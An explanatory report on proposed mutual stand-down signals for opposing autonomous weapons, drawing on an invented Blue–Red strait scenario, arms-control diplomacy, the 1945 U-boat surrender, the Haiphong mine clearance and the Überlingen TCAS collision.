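# Stand-down signals and automated ceasefires between opposing autonomous forces

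## What a mutual stand-down signal is and how far the idea has got

A mutual stand-down signal is a machine-readable message that the autonomous weapons of two opposing sides would both recognise and respond to by ceasing to attack. An autonomous weapon here means one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. No working example of the signal is publicly known. There is a small literature on related devices, such as hotlines, markings and shared radio frequencies for uncrewed craft, and there are a few precedents in other fields, such as the systems that keep airliners from colliding.

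Diplomats describe the weapons in almost the same words. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in, even if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand. The category is older than artificial intelligence. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out that it includes anti-personnel mines, since they explode when someone steps on them. A stand-down signal requires weapons that can receive it, and a simple mine has no receiver, so no order can reach it when the war ends.

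A mutual stand-down signal would act on both sides' machines, which distinguishes it from negotiated ceasefires, hotlines and recall switches. A negotiated ceasefire is an agreement between people, and it usually settles where forces may stand, how long the truce lasts and who monitors it. The signal would only stop the shooting, possibly before anyone had agreed on anything else. A hotline connects leaders or officers, who must then give their own orders. A recall switch stops the weapons of the side that uses it but not the opponent's, so a commander has good reason not to use it first.

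### Why anyone would automate a halt

The argument for stand-down signals starts from the speed of combat between machines. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a worry that combat will accelerate until people cannot follow it, with each side handing more control to machines because it expects the other to do so. Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". A misjudgement or a stray shot could then grow into a large engagement before a human had time to intervene, which is also called a flash war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, had already argued that the need to fight at machine speed could raise the risk of unintended escalation. These are all forecasts, and the nearest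 observed parallel that Horowitz and Scharre offer is in financial markets, where trading algorithms have triggered one another.

Diplomacy would have a second problem even in a slow war, because craft that lose their radio links cannot receive a recall order. Militaries want autonomy partly so that craft can carry on when those links fail. If leaders agreed to stop, some of their weapons might go on fighting, and these attacks could wreck the truce talks. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans in the War of 1812, which armies fought after the peace treaty was signed because the news had not reached them.

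### Blue and Red

An invented case illustrates the difficulties. Two states, Blue and Red, each keep 200 autonomous craft in a contested strait: 120 in the air, 60 on the surface and 20 underwater. Neither government wants a war. A Blue surface craft misreads the approach of a Red drone and fires on it, and a Red craft fires back.

Suppose that craft on each side share reports of attack, and that the number of craft fighting doubles every ten seconds. If two are fighting at the start, 256 are fighting after 70 seconds, and all 400 before 80 seconds. The ten-second doubling time is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure. If the number doubled every minute instead, all 400 would be fighting in a little under eight minutes, which is still little time to find the right officer in the other capital, establish what happened and agree to stop.

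Suppose both governments want to stop. If Blue recalls its craft first, Red's 200 craft will keep attacking until Red recalls them, and Red faces the same risk if it goes first. A shared signal, if it worked, would remove that delay, but it would also give an attacker something new to interfere with.

Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that nobody can receive it. Red may have switched on its jammers at the first shot to cut Blue's drones off from their controllers, and the same noise would now block the halt signal. Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver takes for a real one. An officer on one side, or a third party with a transmitter, could use it to make Blue's whole force stop firing while Red's craft kept shooting. Replay means recording a genuine message and sending it again later. A halt that both sides honoured on Monday could be sent again on Thursday,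 and the copy would match the original exactly even though nobody had ordered a new halt.

### The steps any scheme needs

A workable scheme has to get through six steps.

1. Decide. Someone must hold the authority to send the halt, and the two sides must settle whose machines act on it. In a direct halt, a weapon itself obeys a signal from the opponent. In a relayed halt, the opponent's message goes to a side's own command system, which then orders its own weapons to stop. A joint halt needs authorisation from both sides, and a third-party halt leaves the authority with a neutral body.
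2. Authenticate. The receiver must be able to tell that the message came from an authorised sender and that it is fresh.
3. Deliver. The message has to reach craft in the air, on the surface and under water, through whatever jamming is under way. Ordinary radio hardly penetrates seawater, so Blue's 20 submerged craft are a separate problem from its 120 aircraft.
4. Stop together. If one side's weapons fall silent even a minute before the other's, that minute is an opportunity, and commanders will plan around it.
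5. Check. Each side needs to watch what the other's craft do (monitoring) and judge whether they have met the obligation to stop (verification). It also has to allow for stragglers, the weapons that go on attacking because the message never reached them or because they could not comply.
6. Resume. The parties need a rule for how permission to attack comes back. Without one, a single false halt could disarm a fleet indefinitely, and no navy would install the receiver.

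### What Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021

The 2021 CNAS paper presents confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to build trust and avoid unintended war. Horowitz and Scharre offered them as preliminary ideas for discussion and did not advocate any of them.

The proposal most relevant to a halt is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies and set up regular consultation. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on maritime prize law, which governed warships and privateers that spent months out of touch with their governments, because those captains were in practice autonomous too. The new agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet. It could also cover notice of deployments in disputed areas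 and a hotline for handling incidents as they happen. Each side could judge the other's compliance by watching how its weapons behave, even though it cannot read their code.

The hotline is the part closest to a stand-down signal. If a Blue officer phoned a Red officer and both then recalled their craft, that would be a relayed halt, with people as the relay. It would happen at the speed of a phone conversation, and no weapon would take instructions from the other side.

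A "shoot-second posture" applies more directly to the machines themselves. Each state would declare that its autonomous systems fire only after someone fires on them, and if every state did so, the result could be stable. But the posture doesn't help end a fight, because it sets a condition for opening fire and none for stopping. If Blue fires by mistake, Red's craft are allowed to fire back, which then allows the rest of Blue's force to fire. From then on, every craft in the strait is acting within its rules.

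Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or a radio broadcast to show adversaries how autonomous they are. A stand-down signal would also need a standard broadcast that the other side's receivers can read. But here the weapon only sends information about itself, while a stand-down signal would require it to receive information. They also warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. Their last measure in this group, closing some areas to autonomous systems, would reduce encounters. They concede that agreement is hardest in the regions where an incident is most likely, and a contested strait is one of those.

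They argue that, in general, the best rules are those that a state harms itself by breaking, such as the ban on perfidy, which includes faking a surrender to attack. Troops who have met one false surrender stop accepting real ones. A fake stand-down would have much the same effect. It might win one engagement, but the opponent would then disconnect its receiver.

Later writing on the incidents agreement has not developed it into a stand-down command. Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, called for basic guidelines and "off-ramps" that governments could use after an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats the agreement as a forum for sharing information about deployments.

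### Signals and frequencies in the 2024 CNAS report

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, is more specific about radio. It covers encounters between the United States and China up to 2039 that involve uncrewed aircraft and vessels, whether autonomous or remotely piloted. Shugart extends rules that both navies already accept, such as the international collision regulations and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which rely on established signals and frequencies. Three of his recommendations are relevant to a halt.

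Shugart recommends standard signals and communications for uncrewed craft, including working frequencies for communicating with crewed ships and aircraft "as feasible". A Blue destroyer could then hail a Red drone boat and perhaps get an answer, but the recommendation does not oblige the boat or its controller to do what the destroyer asks. It also covers only communication between crewed and uncrewed craft, and all 400 craft in the strait are uncrewed.

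Another recommendation is a mechanism to indicate that an operator has lost control of a craft. Ships already have something similar, since a vessel that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night. Such an indicator could prevent some flash wars, because Red might hold its fire if it knew that Blue had lost control of the attacking craft. It would not have helped with the shot that started the fight in the strait, because Blue's craft had a working link and was following its program, which misjudged the situation. Horowitz and Scharre had described this kind of event in 2021, in which a system does something its commander would not have wanted without malfunctioning. Even when the indicator did come on, it would only report the loss of control, not stop the weapon.

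Shugart proposes that both sides avoid blinding the sensors that uncrewed craft use for navigation and collision avoidance, or disrupting their control and communication systems. Of the recommendations, this might do the most for a halt, because each side could still reach its own craft to relay one. But Shugart also expects both sides to concentrate on disrupting each other's communications once fighting starts. Under the proposals, either side may at any time declare its uncrewed systems exempt, for as long as it needs, from everything except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. A government that believes it has just been attacked has good reason to use that exemption. Shugart accepts that the measures may be of limited use in a full-blown crisis, a point repeated in War on the Rocks (2024).

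The field behind these proposals is very small. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a one-day workshop on a draft of Shugart's report. One participant guessed that the people in the room had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than everyone before them combined. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, helped pay for the project and so had some interest in the work seeming new, but the remark is consistent with how little has been published.

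### Where governments stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have fielded a mutual stand-down signal or offered one to an opponent. A private arrangement is possible, since militaries keep their weapons' command links secret, but a signal meant to deter a flash war would lose much of its value if the other side did not know about it.

The closest thing to a mutual stand-down signal in a diplomatic text is a clause in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS. Under it, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner", or that they carry mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The draft also suggests limits on how long such weapons operate, over what area and in how many engagements. These duties fall on the weapons' owner, so Blue could switch off its own craft, but nothing in the draft provides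 for a signal from an opponent. The wording was provisional, since the experts worked on the understanding that nothing had consensus until everything did. They adopted their final report in September 2026.

That work went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026. The convention has 128 states parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open negotiations on a binding protocol. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology.

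In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed during the last night of drafting. At about two in the morning it was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the result a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she allowed that one could see the glass as half empty. According to both accounts, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

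Two governments could agree on a stand-down signal by themselves. The 1963 hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement were both deals between only the United States and the Soviet Union, and Shugart observes that a norm may be easier to adopt when only one other party has to be persuaded. When Shugart wrote, however, the United States and China were not using comparable military links, and China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore them.

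## Choosing who sends the halt, whose machines obey and what they do

Two governments would have to agree not only on who may send a stand-down signal and which machines act on it, but also on what "stop" means for a drone, a missile or a mine, because these weapons differ greatly in how much anyone can control them once they are launched or laid. No such system has been fielded, so the evidence comes from older cases in which crews or timers stopped the weapons, and the rest is reasoning about how command links work.

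### Four routes from sender to weapon

In a direct halt, a Red officer authorises the message, a Red transmitter broadcasts it, and the receiver on each Blue craft checks it and blocks the craft from firing. Red's own craft have to obey the same broadcast, or Red could stop Blue's force from firing while continuing to fire itself. Once the officer has decided, the rest might take a second or two, so no other arrangement between the two sides is faster, but none is easier to abuse. A Red commander could send the halt just before an attack by crewed warships, which the signal doesn't affect, and Blue's 200 craft would hold their fire throughout the attack. Anyone who stole Red's key, the secret code that marks a message as Red's, could also stop Blue's craft from firing. If a strike destroyed Red's command post, Blue's craft would lose the only foreign sender whose messages they accept, although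 Blue could still recall them over its own links.

In a relayed halt, Red sends its message to Blue's command post, where an officer accepts it and uses Blue's existing links to order its craft to stop. Blue's weapons never have to accept a message from Red. A thief with Red's key could only send a false request to a Blue officer, who can check it by calling Red on the hotline. But if the officer takes two minutes to read, confirm and pass on the request, all 400 craft will be fighting before the order goes out, given the ten-second doubling time assumed for the strait. Software could accept the request in a second, but then a thief with Red's key could stop Blue's craft, as in a direct halt. A Blue commander could also delay the order to let a promising attack finish. If Blue's command post has been destroyed, nobody can relay the halt, which is a serious weakness because command posts are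 among an attacker's first targets.

In a joint halt, each weapon stops only if the message carries both sides' signatures. Blue drafts the halt, signs it and sends it to Red. Red checks the terms, adds its own signature and returns it, and either side then broadcasts the finished text to all 400 craft. The process is only as fast as the slower government. No single officer can misuse the system, and a thief would need both sides' keys to forge a halt. But either government can prevent a halt by doing nothing, and so can a bomb on either command post. Each side could keep a copy of its key at a second post, though that would give a thief a second place to steal it from. The two sides could also save time by exchanging signed halts in peacetime, so that whoever needed one had only to add a signature and broadcast it. One officer could then stop both fleets alone, as in a direct halt.

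In a third-party halt, a United Nations office or a state that both sides trust might watch the strait and broadcast the signal to both forces. People who are not under fire would make one decision instead of two, but they would first have to notice the fight and judge that neither government wants it. If that takes ten minutes, the signal would come after the flash war had ended. Anyone who stole the key could stop all 400 craft at once, which would favour whichever side had the stronger crewed forces nearby, or a third state that wanted both fleets out of the way. If the weapons received the signal directly from the neutral body, the arrangement would survive the loss of a Blue or Red command post. It would still depend on the neutral transmitter, which the winning side would have a motive to jam.

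The choice depends on whether the two governments fear a slow halt or a false one more. Only a direct halt, or an automated version of one of the others, is quick enough for a fight that doubles every ten seconds. Most navies would probably rather risk a slow halt than a false one, which favours the relayed arrangement, and that arrangement also has a large-scale precedent.

### The orders to German submarines in May 1945

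When Germany surrendered, some of its submarines were underwater and out of sight of both sides. The Allies wrote the orders for them, and the German command transmitted those orders on its own frequencies. The National Archives' *Germany Surrenders Unconditionally* (1945) reproduces the text. Each boat was to surface at once and stay surfaced, then report its number and position in plain language to the nearest Allied coast station. It was to fly a large black or blue flag by day and burn its navigation lights by night. The crew was to throw the ammunition overboard and remove the breechblocks from the guns and the firing pistols from the torpedoes. The German stations were to repeat the message every two hours.

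A companion message divided the sea into six areas, with a route or destination for each, and called for a position report every eight hours. The boats also had to obey any instruction from any Allied authority. The halt was therefore relayed only at the start, and once a boat had surfaced and reported, the Allies could command it directly.

Allied crews could see or hear the result of nearly every instruction in these orders. This mattered because a US Navy spokesman announced on 12 May that American forces would attack any submerged submarine immediately, according to Papers Past's *On the Seas*, a newspaper report of the time. Legion Magazine reports that a Canadian Liberator bomber made two passes over U-889 before the submarine's crew hoisted the black flag, and that the airmen were arming their depth charges by then.

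Most U-boats obeyed. Waller (2014), in *The U-Boats that Survived*, counts 49 that surrendered from sea, while the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe* gives 52. Boyd (2025), in *The Surrender of the U-Boat Fleet 1945*, notes that the great majority of the fleet gave up on 7 May or shortly afterwards. The exceptions are more useful to a designer because each shows a different way a halt can fail.

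On 4 May, before the general surrender, the German navy told its submarines to cease operations, but some kept attacking. U-boats sank the steamer *Black Point* off Rhode Island on the night of 5 May and two more merchant ships off Scotland on 7 or 8 May. Their crews had either missed the order or ignored it, and outsiders could not tell which.

The captain of U-977 received the genuine signals but did not believe them. In *German U-Boat Surrender 1945*, an extract from his memoir, Schaeffer (2004) recalls that the boat's aerial broke before the radio operator had taken down the sender's name. He decided that the Allies had probably broken the German cipher and were setting a trap, and two further signals did not persuade him to surrender. He proposed sailing to Argentina without attacking anyone, 30 of the 48 men aboard voted to go, and the boat arrived on 17 August. By his own account,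 Schaeffer had obeyed the most important part of the order, to stop sinking ships, but an observer cannot tell whether the captain of a submerged, silent boat means to attack or to go home.

A halt has to reach the forces that might shoot at a surrendering weapon as well as the weapon itself. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the submarine U-1009 reported its position at noon on 9 May as ordered, but an aircraft of the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command attacked it by mistake that afternoon. U-1009 had sent its report to a shore station, and somehow the news did not stop the aircraft. The submarine kept to its surrender course and reached Scotland the next morning.

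### What the command has to contain

The crews of 1945 could use common sense to fill gaps in their orders. In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre argue that an officer can act on guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but that no AI system at the time could. AI models have since become much better at interpreting such orders, but the two fleets would still have to interpret them identically, and neither side can inspect the other's software. A stand-down command is safer if it leaves nothing to interpretation, which requires specifying at least the area, the duration, the weapons covered and the rule on self-defence.

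The area could be a box on the chart, for example the strait between two lines of longitude. The command must cover shots fired into the box as well as shots fired inside it, or Red could move its boats a kilometre outside and keep shooting into it. The command also needs a rule for a craft that cannot determine its position. The cautious rule is for the craft to act as if it were inside the box.

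The surrender of 1945 had no end date. A halt between two undefeated navies needs one, or a false message could disarm a fleet for good. Thirty minutes might be enough for two governments to get on the telephone, and they could renew it with a fresh message. The command must also settle what happens when the time runs out. If weapons return to attacking by themselves, the last minute of the halt becomes a countdown, and each side will use it to line up its first shots. It would be safer for each craft to go on holding fire until its own commanders release it. (An expiring permission applies the same default to ordinary operations, with no halt message at all.)

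The two sides would bargain hardest over which weapons to include. A halt that covered only uncrewed craft would help the navy with more destroyers, whose guns and missiles could keep firing. The Allied orders of 1945 covered every class of weapon, each with its own instruction. Warships were to point their guns along the centreline and unload their torpedo tubes, and ships at sea were to show vertical searchlight beams at night. Naval aircraft were to stay on the ground or, if already flying, return to base immediately. The Germans were also to disconnect the harbour minefields they controlled from shore. The two sides could do the same with a digital command by agreeing beforehand on a short code for each class of weapon and the response to it.

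### Why self-defence can restart the fighting

Soldiers under a ceasefire normally keep the right to defend themselves, and any navy would want the same for its boats. But a broad exception, which lets a craft fire on whatever attacks it, could restart the fighting. Suppose a Red munition that never received the halt hits a Blue boat, and a second Blue boat fires on the nearest Red craft. Red's craft, which have been obeying the halt, now register an attack by Blue and may fire as well. A halt with a broad self-defence clause therefore becomes Horowitz and Scharre's "shoot-second posture" as soon as it takes effect.

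Governments also stretch the term "self-defence". In 1969 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Moorer, sent the Secretary of Defense a plan to close North Vietnam's main port with mines. In *Haiphong Complex Mine Plan*, Moorer (1969) called the operation a lawful exercise of collective self-defence. He also denied that mining was offensive, on the grounds that any ship that hit a mine would have chosen to enter waters openly declared unsafe. A rule that allowed machines to "defend themselves" would carry that ambiguity into the software.

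A narrow exception would let a craft shoot down a munition heading for it but not fire on the craft that launched it. This would break the chain of retaliation, but Blue would have to accept that a few of its boats might be hit after the halt and that nothing would fire back at the attacker. That is easier to accept for boats without crews, since the loss is only money. It is much harder near a destroyer with 300 people aboard, so commanders would surely insist on making the decision about crewed ships themselves.

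Even the narrow exception depends on telling an incoming munition from a drone that is flying home. The fight in the strait began when a Blue craft misread an approach, and the same software would be making this judgement. Separate routes home for each side would help. The Allies did something similar in 1945 when they gave the submarines fixed tracks to follow. U-1009 was complying when the aircraft attacked it, and an autonomous boat with a broad self-defence rule would have been allowed to fire back at a pilot who had made an honest mistake.

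### What each weapon can still do

A patrol drone, an armed aircraft that returns to base after its mission, has the simplest task. It can hold its fire within a second of accepting the message and has fuel left to fly elsewhere. Sending it home calms things down by moving it away from the opponent, but also lets it refuel and rearm. Circling in place keeps it in view but risks running it out of fuel. A surface boat can cut its engines, point its gun along its centreline and stay like that for days.

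Loitering munitions are harder to stand down. They circle over an area in search of a target, then dive on it and explode, and many have no landing gear because they are not expected to return. Those that cannot land have to ditch in the sea. A single forged halt message could therefore send every airborne munition into the water, and cancelling the halt afterwards would not recover them.

On 5 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz's staff apparently sent German submarine crews the codeword "Regenbogen" (rainbow), the signal to sink their own boats. Dönitz seems to have withdrawn it within eight minutes, yet the Naval History and Heritage Command records that crews scuttled 87 submarines that day. A stand-down signal should therefore trigger the reversible step first. A loitering munition, for example, should break off and circle, and ditch only when its battery is nearly flat, which would leave some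 time to discover that the halt was false.

A missile in its last seconds cannot comply. A subsonic anti-ship missile typically flies at 300 metres per second, so it covers the final three kilometres in ten seconds. Many missiles also have no receiver to take a new order. Some test missiles carry a code that destroys them in flight, but a navy would be reluctant to give an opponent such a code. The practical answer is for the command to allow a grace period, at least as long as the longest missile flight, during which neither side would count a hit as a breach.

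Underwater craft can stop attacking as soon as they receive the order, but it may take a long time to reach them. Deciding what they should do next is also harder than it was in 1945. Surfacing reveals a submarine's position, and staying hidden is most of its protection. Horowitz and Scharre note that submarines in the First World War could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and those rules collapsed. The German crews of 1945 surfaced after their government had surrendered, but neither Blue nor Red has lost, and the other side could easily capture an uncrewed craft on the surface and take it apart.

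### Mines, which no message reaches

Most mines have no receiver. The Germans could disconnect the harbour minefields they controlled by cable, but the others stayed dangerous until someone cleared them. After the surrender the Allies kept German minesweeping crews in service, with more than 28,000 people and nearly 400 vessels at the peak. The crews cleared over 2,700 mines before the Allies largely disbanded the organisation in January 1948. The surrender of the submarines had taken a little over three months, counting the two that went to Argentina.

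The American mines at Haiphong are a closer parallel, because the side that laid the weapons agreed with its opponent to make them safe. On 9 May 1972 nine US Navy and Marine aircraft dropped 36 mines into the approaches to the port in about two minutes, according to a naval aviation chronology on HistoryCentral. The crews had set the mines to stay inactive for 72 hours so that merchant ships could leave, as Moorer's plan had proposed three years earlier. The owner could program this delay before launch but could not change it afterwards. Over the next eight months aircraft laid 108 of these large mines and more than 11,000 smaller ones called destructors, which exploded when metal disturbed their magnetic field.

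The two governments signed a protocol on 27 January 1973 that required the United States to neutralise its mines. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam* describes the clearance, which began on 6 February with wooden-hulled minesweepers offshore. Helicopters towing sleds did much of the remaining sweeping. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Mine Countermeasures* (1975) explains that sending surface minesweepers inshore would have been suicidal because the destructors were so sensitive and the water so shallow. Washington suspended the work on 17 April because it judged that Hanoi was not keeping to the peace agreement. Work resumed on 18 June, and the task force left on 18 July, nearly six months after the signing.

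As the suspension shows, when stopping a weapon takes months of the owner's labour, the owner can pause the clearing whenever it is unhappy with something else in the agreement. A halt that takes effect in seconds gives neither side this leverage.

Wikipedia's *Operation End Sweep* reports that only one mine is believed to have exploded during the whole clearance, on 9 March. That suggests nearly all the others were already inactive when the sweepers reached them. Nobody could be sure from the surface, because inactive mines look the same as live ones, so in April the Navy took an old landing ship, filled its empty spaces with polyurethane foam to keep it afloat and sailed it through the Haiphong channel eight times with a volunteer crew. NAVSEA's *Foam "Sink-Proofing" of LST for Test of Haiphong Minesweeping* calls the ship a "guinea pig". The North Vietnamese had no reason to take the Americans'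 word that the mines were inactive.

Instead of being cleared, mines can be built to expire. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on landmines and booby traps, requires anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft to be designed so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

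Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may still be live after a month and one after four months. If the first mechanism misses 100, the back-up must disable at least 99 of them. If the 11,000 destructors in North Vietnam had met the same standard, as many as 1,100 could have been live 30 days after laying and 11 after 120 days. These are requirements for design and construction, so they do not guarantee that the mines will work as intended after a winter in the mud. The protocol also let states delay compliance by up to nine years for mines they had already made.

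For other remotely delivered mines, such as those meant for tanks, the treaty requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rate. It excludes anti-ship mines at sea, so it would not bind Blue or Red in the strait. The 2025 draft on autonomous weapons calls for states to be able to deactivate them in "a timely manner". The mines treaty is useful as a model because it shows that governments have been willing to replace a phrase like that with a percentage and a number of days.

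Timers can be set shorter than the treaty requires. *Cranes Big Bang Furthers End of Land Mines* (1998), a Pentagon news story, reports that American "smart" mines could destroy or deactivate themselves after a preset time of four hours to 15 days. Even four hours, though quick for a minefield, is far too slow for a flash war. To join a halt that takes seconds, a mine would need a receiver and an off switch that its owner could reverse, and an opponent could attack the receiver.

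### Counting the craft in the strait

Suppose the halt goes out 60 seconds after the first shot, when 128 of the 400 craft are fighting, and reaches every receiver above water at once. Each side has 70 patrol drones and 50 loitering munitions in the air, and six of the munitions are in their final dive. Each side also has 20 underwater craft, of which 15 patrol and raise an aerial every half hour, and five lie on the seabed as mines with a 24-hour timer. All of these figures are invented. The governments have agreed on the following responses.

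| Craft on each side | Number | Agreed response | Unable to comply within one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol drones | 70 | Hold fire, fly home on a fixed route | 0 |
| Loitering munitions | 50 | Break off and circle, ditch when the battery runs low | 6 |
| Surface boats | 60 | Hold fire, stop engines, centre the gun, show a light | 0 |
| Underwater patrol craft | 15 | Hold fire, report position at the next radio contact | 15 |
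| Seabed mines | 5 | Switch off when the timer runs out | 5 |

Complying here means ceasing to attack. The flight home takes longer, but nobody gets hurt during it. On each side, 26 craft cannot comply within the minute, for a total of 52 out of 400, or 13%. The table leaves out the roughly even chance that one of the 15 patrol craft, which each listen once in 30 minutes, happens to have its aerial up.

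The 52 fall into two groups that need different remedies. The 12 munitions in their final dive will hit or miss within seconds. If the halt had gone out after 20 seconds, when only eight craft were fighting, at most eight could have been in that dive. The 40 underwater craft would be out of reach whenever the halt went out. They may not have received the alarm either and may still be patrolling under their peacetime rules, but no commander could count on that.

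Missiles are in addition to the 400 craft. If a boat fired one at a target 30 kilometres away just before the halt, the missile would have covered 18 kilometres after a minute and would still have 12 to go. A one-minute grace period would therefore be too short for this strait, and the two sides would need at least 100 seconds.

Whether the other 348 craft hold their fire then depends on the self-defence rule. If each of the 12 diving munitions draws one return shot under a broad exception, twelve craft are fighting again. If their number doubles every ten seconds as before, all 348 will have rejoined the fight within 50 seconds. Under the narrow exception, the boats try to shoot down the munitions but do not fire at the craft that launched them. Blue and Red might lose up to six boats each.

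## What aircraft collision avoidance shows about machines of different owners agreeing

A halt in the strait would require 400 machines from two rival states to read one message the same way within seconds. Airliners have done something similar since 1990, when the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) entered regular service. If two airliners are on course to collide, their TCAS computers agree on which will climb and which will descend, even if the airlines that own them have never dealt with each other. No ground controller takes part, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre.

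A booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, traces work on collision avoidance back to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Engineers first tried devices that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical, partly because two aircraft that dodge independently may dodge the same way. Preventing that requires a reliable link between them.

### How two aircraft agree

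TCAS sends out a radio query about once a second. The other aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers such queries automatically, replies with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS works out the distance from the delay before the reply, and the bearing from a directional antenna. It cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

The computer then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest. It makes a similar estimate for height. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic warning when about 48 seconds remain and a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, at about 35. Fixed limits on distance and height cover aircraft that drift together too slowly for the time estimate to work. The thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser. Within about 1,000 feet of the ground, TCAS gives no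 resolution advisories.

The computer chooses between climbing and descending by projecting the other aircraft's path and modeling both options, assuming the pilot will start to respond within five seconds. It picks the option that leaves more vertical distance, unless that option crosses the other aircraft's altitude and the alternative gives enough separation without crossing.

Usually one computer detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses first. If it chooses to climb, it sends a message restricting the other aircraft to descending, and repeats this every second while the advisory lasts. The second computer must check for such a message before choosing. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, an arbitrary rule always breaks the tie by making the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique identifying number, reverse its choice.

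The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS reduces near-collisions to less than a tenth of what they would be without it. They also found that TCAS would cause a few near-collisions, and regulators accepted that.

### An encounter at 730 knots

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reproduces a log from the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

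Both computers issued a traffic warning when the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart and an advisory 14 seconds later, when they were 7.11 nautical miles apart. The aircraft were closing at about 730 knots, or 1,350 kilometres an hour. At that speed, they would close the remaining distance in 49 seconds from the first point and 35 from the second. TCAS uses a slightly adjusted formula, so these times do not match its thresholds exactly.

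The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its advisory was to descend and the Tupolev's was to climb. If both computers had picked the same direction, the Boeing's would have switched, because it had the higher transponder address.

The pilots had 36 seconds left. If they took five seconds to react, each aircraft had about 30 seconds to climb or descend at the required 1,500 feet a minute. Each would have moved about 700 feet, so they would have passed roughly 1,400 feet apart. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed that the advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them.

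### Why the two aircraft collided

The Tupolev's crew instead followed the air traffic controller in Zurich, who was handling the airspace alone from two workstations and had noticed the conflict late.

| Seconds before collision | Distance (nautical miles) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
| 43 | 8.5 | Level flight | Controller orders a descent |
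| 36 | 7.1 | TCAS: descend | TCAS: climb; crew starts to descend |
| 29 | 5.7 | Descending | Controller repeats the order |
| 22 | 4.3 | TCAS: increase descent | Descending |
| 13 | 2.5 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear | Descending |
| 8 | 1.5 | Descending | TCAS: increase climb |
| 0 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain answered, "He is guiding us down." Either TCAS or the controller's order would have prevented the collision alone. The BFU concluded that the order, though late, would still have worked if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down as well.

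Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to warn Zurich by telephone. The calls failed because technicians in Zurich had switched off the main telephone system for maintenance and the backup had a fault. A halt relayed by one officer phoning another could fail in the same way.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to be confused. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement" after an advisory. The Tupolev's own manual forbade manoeuvres against an advisory, but also ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision. Russia's national rules required a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same altitude to descend, and the Boeing was on the left. The BFU lists the incomplete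 and partly contradictory regulations on TCAS among the causes, but not the Russian rule.

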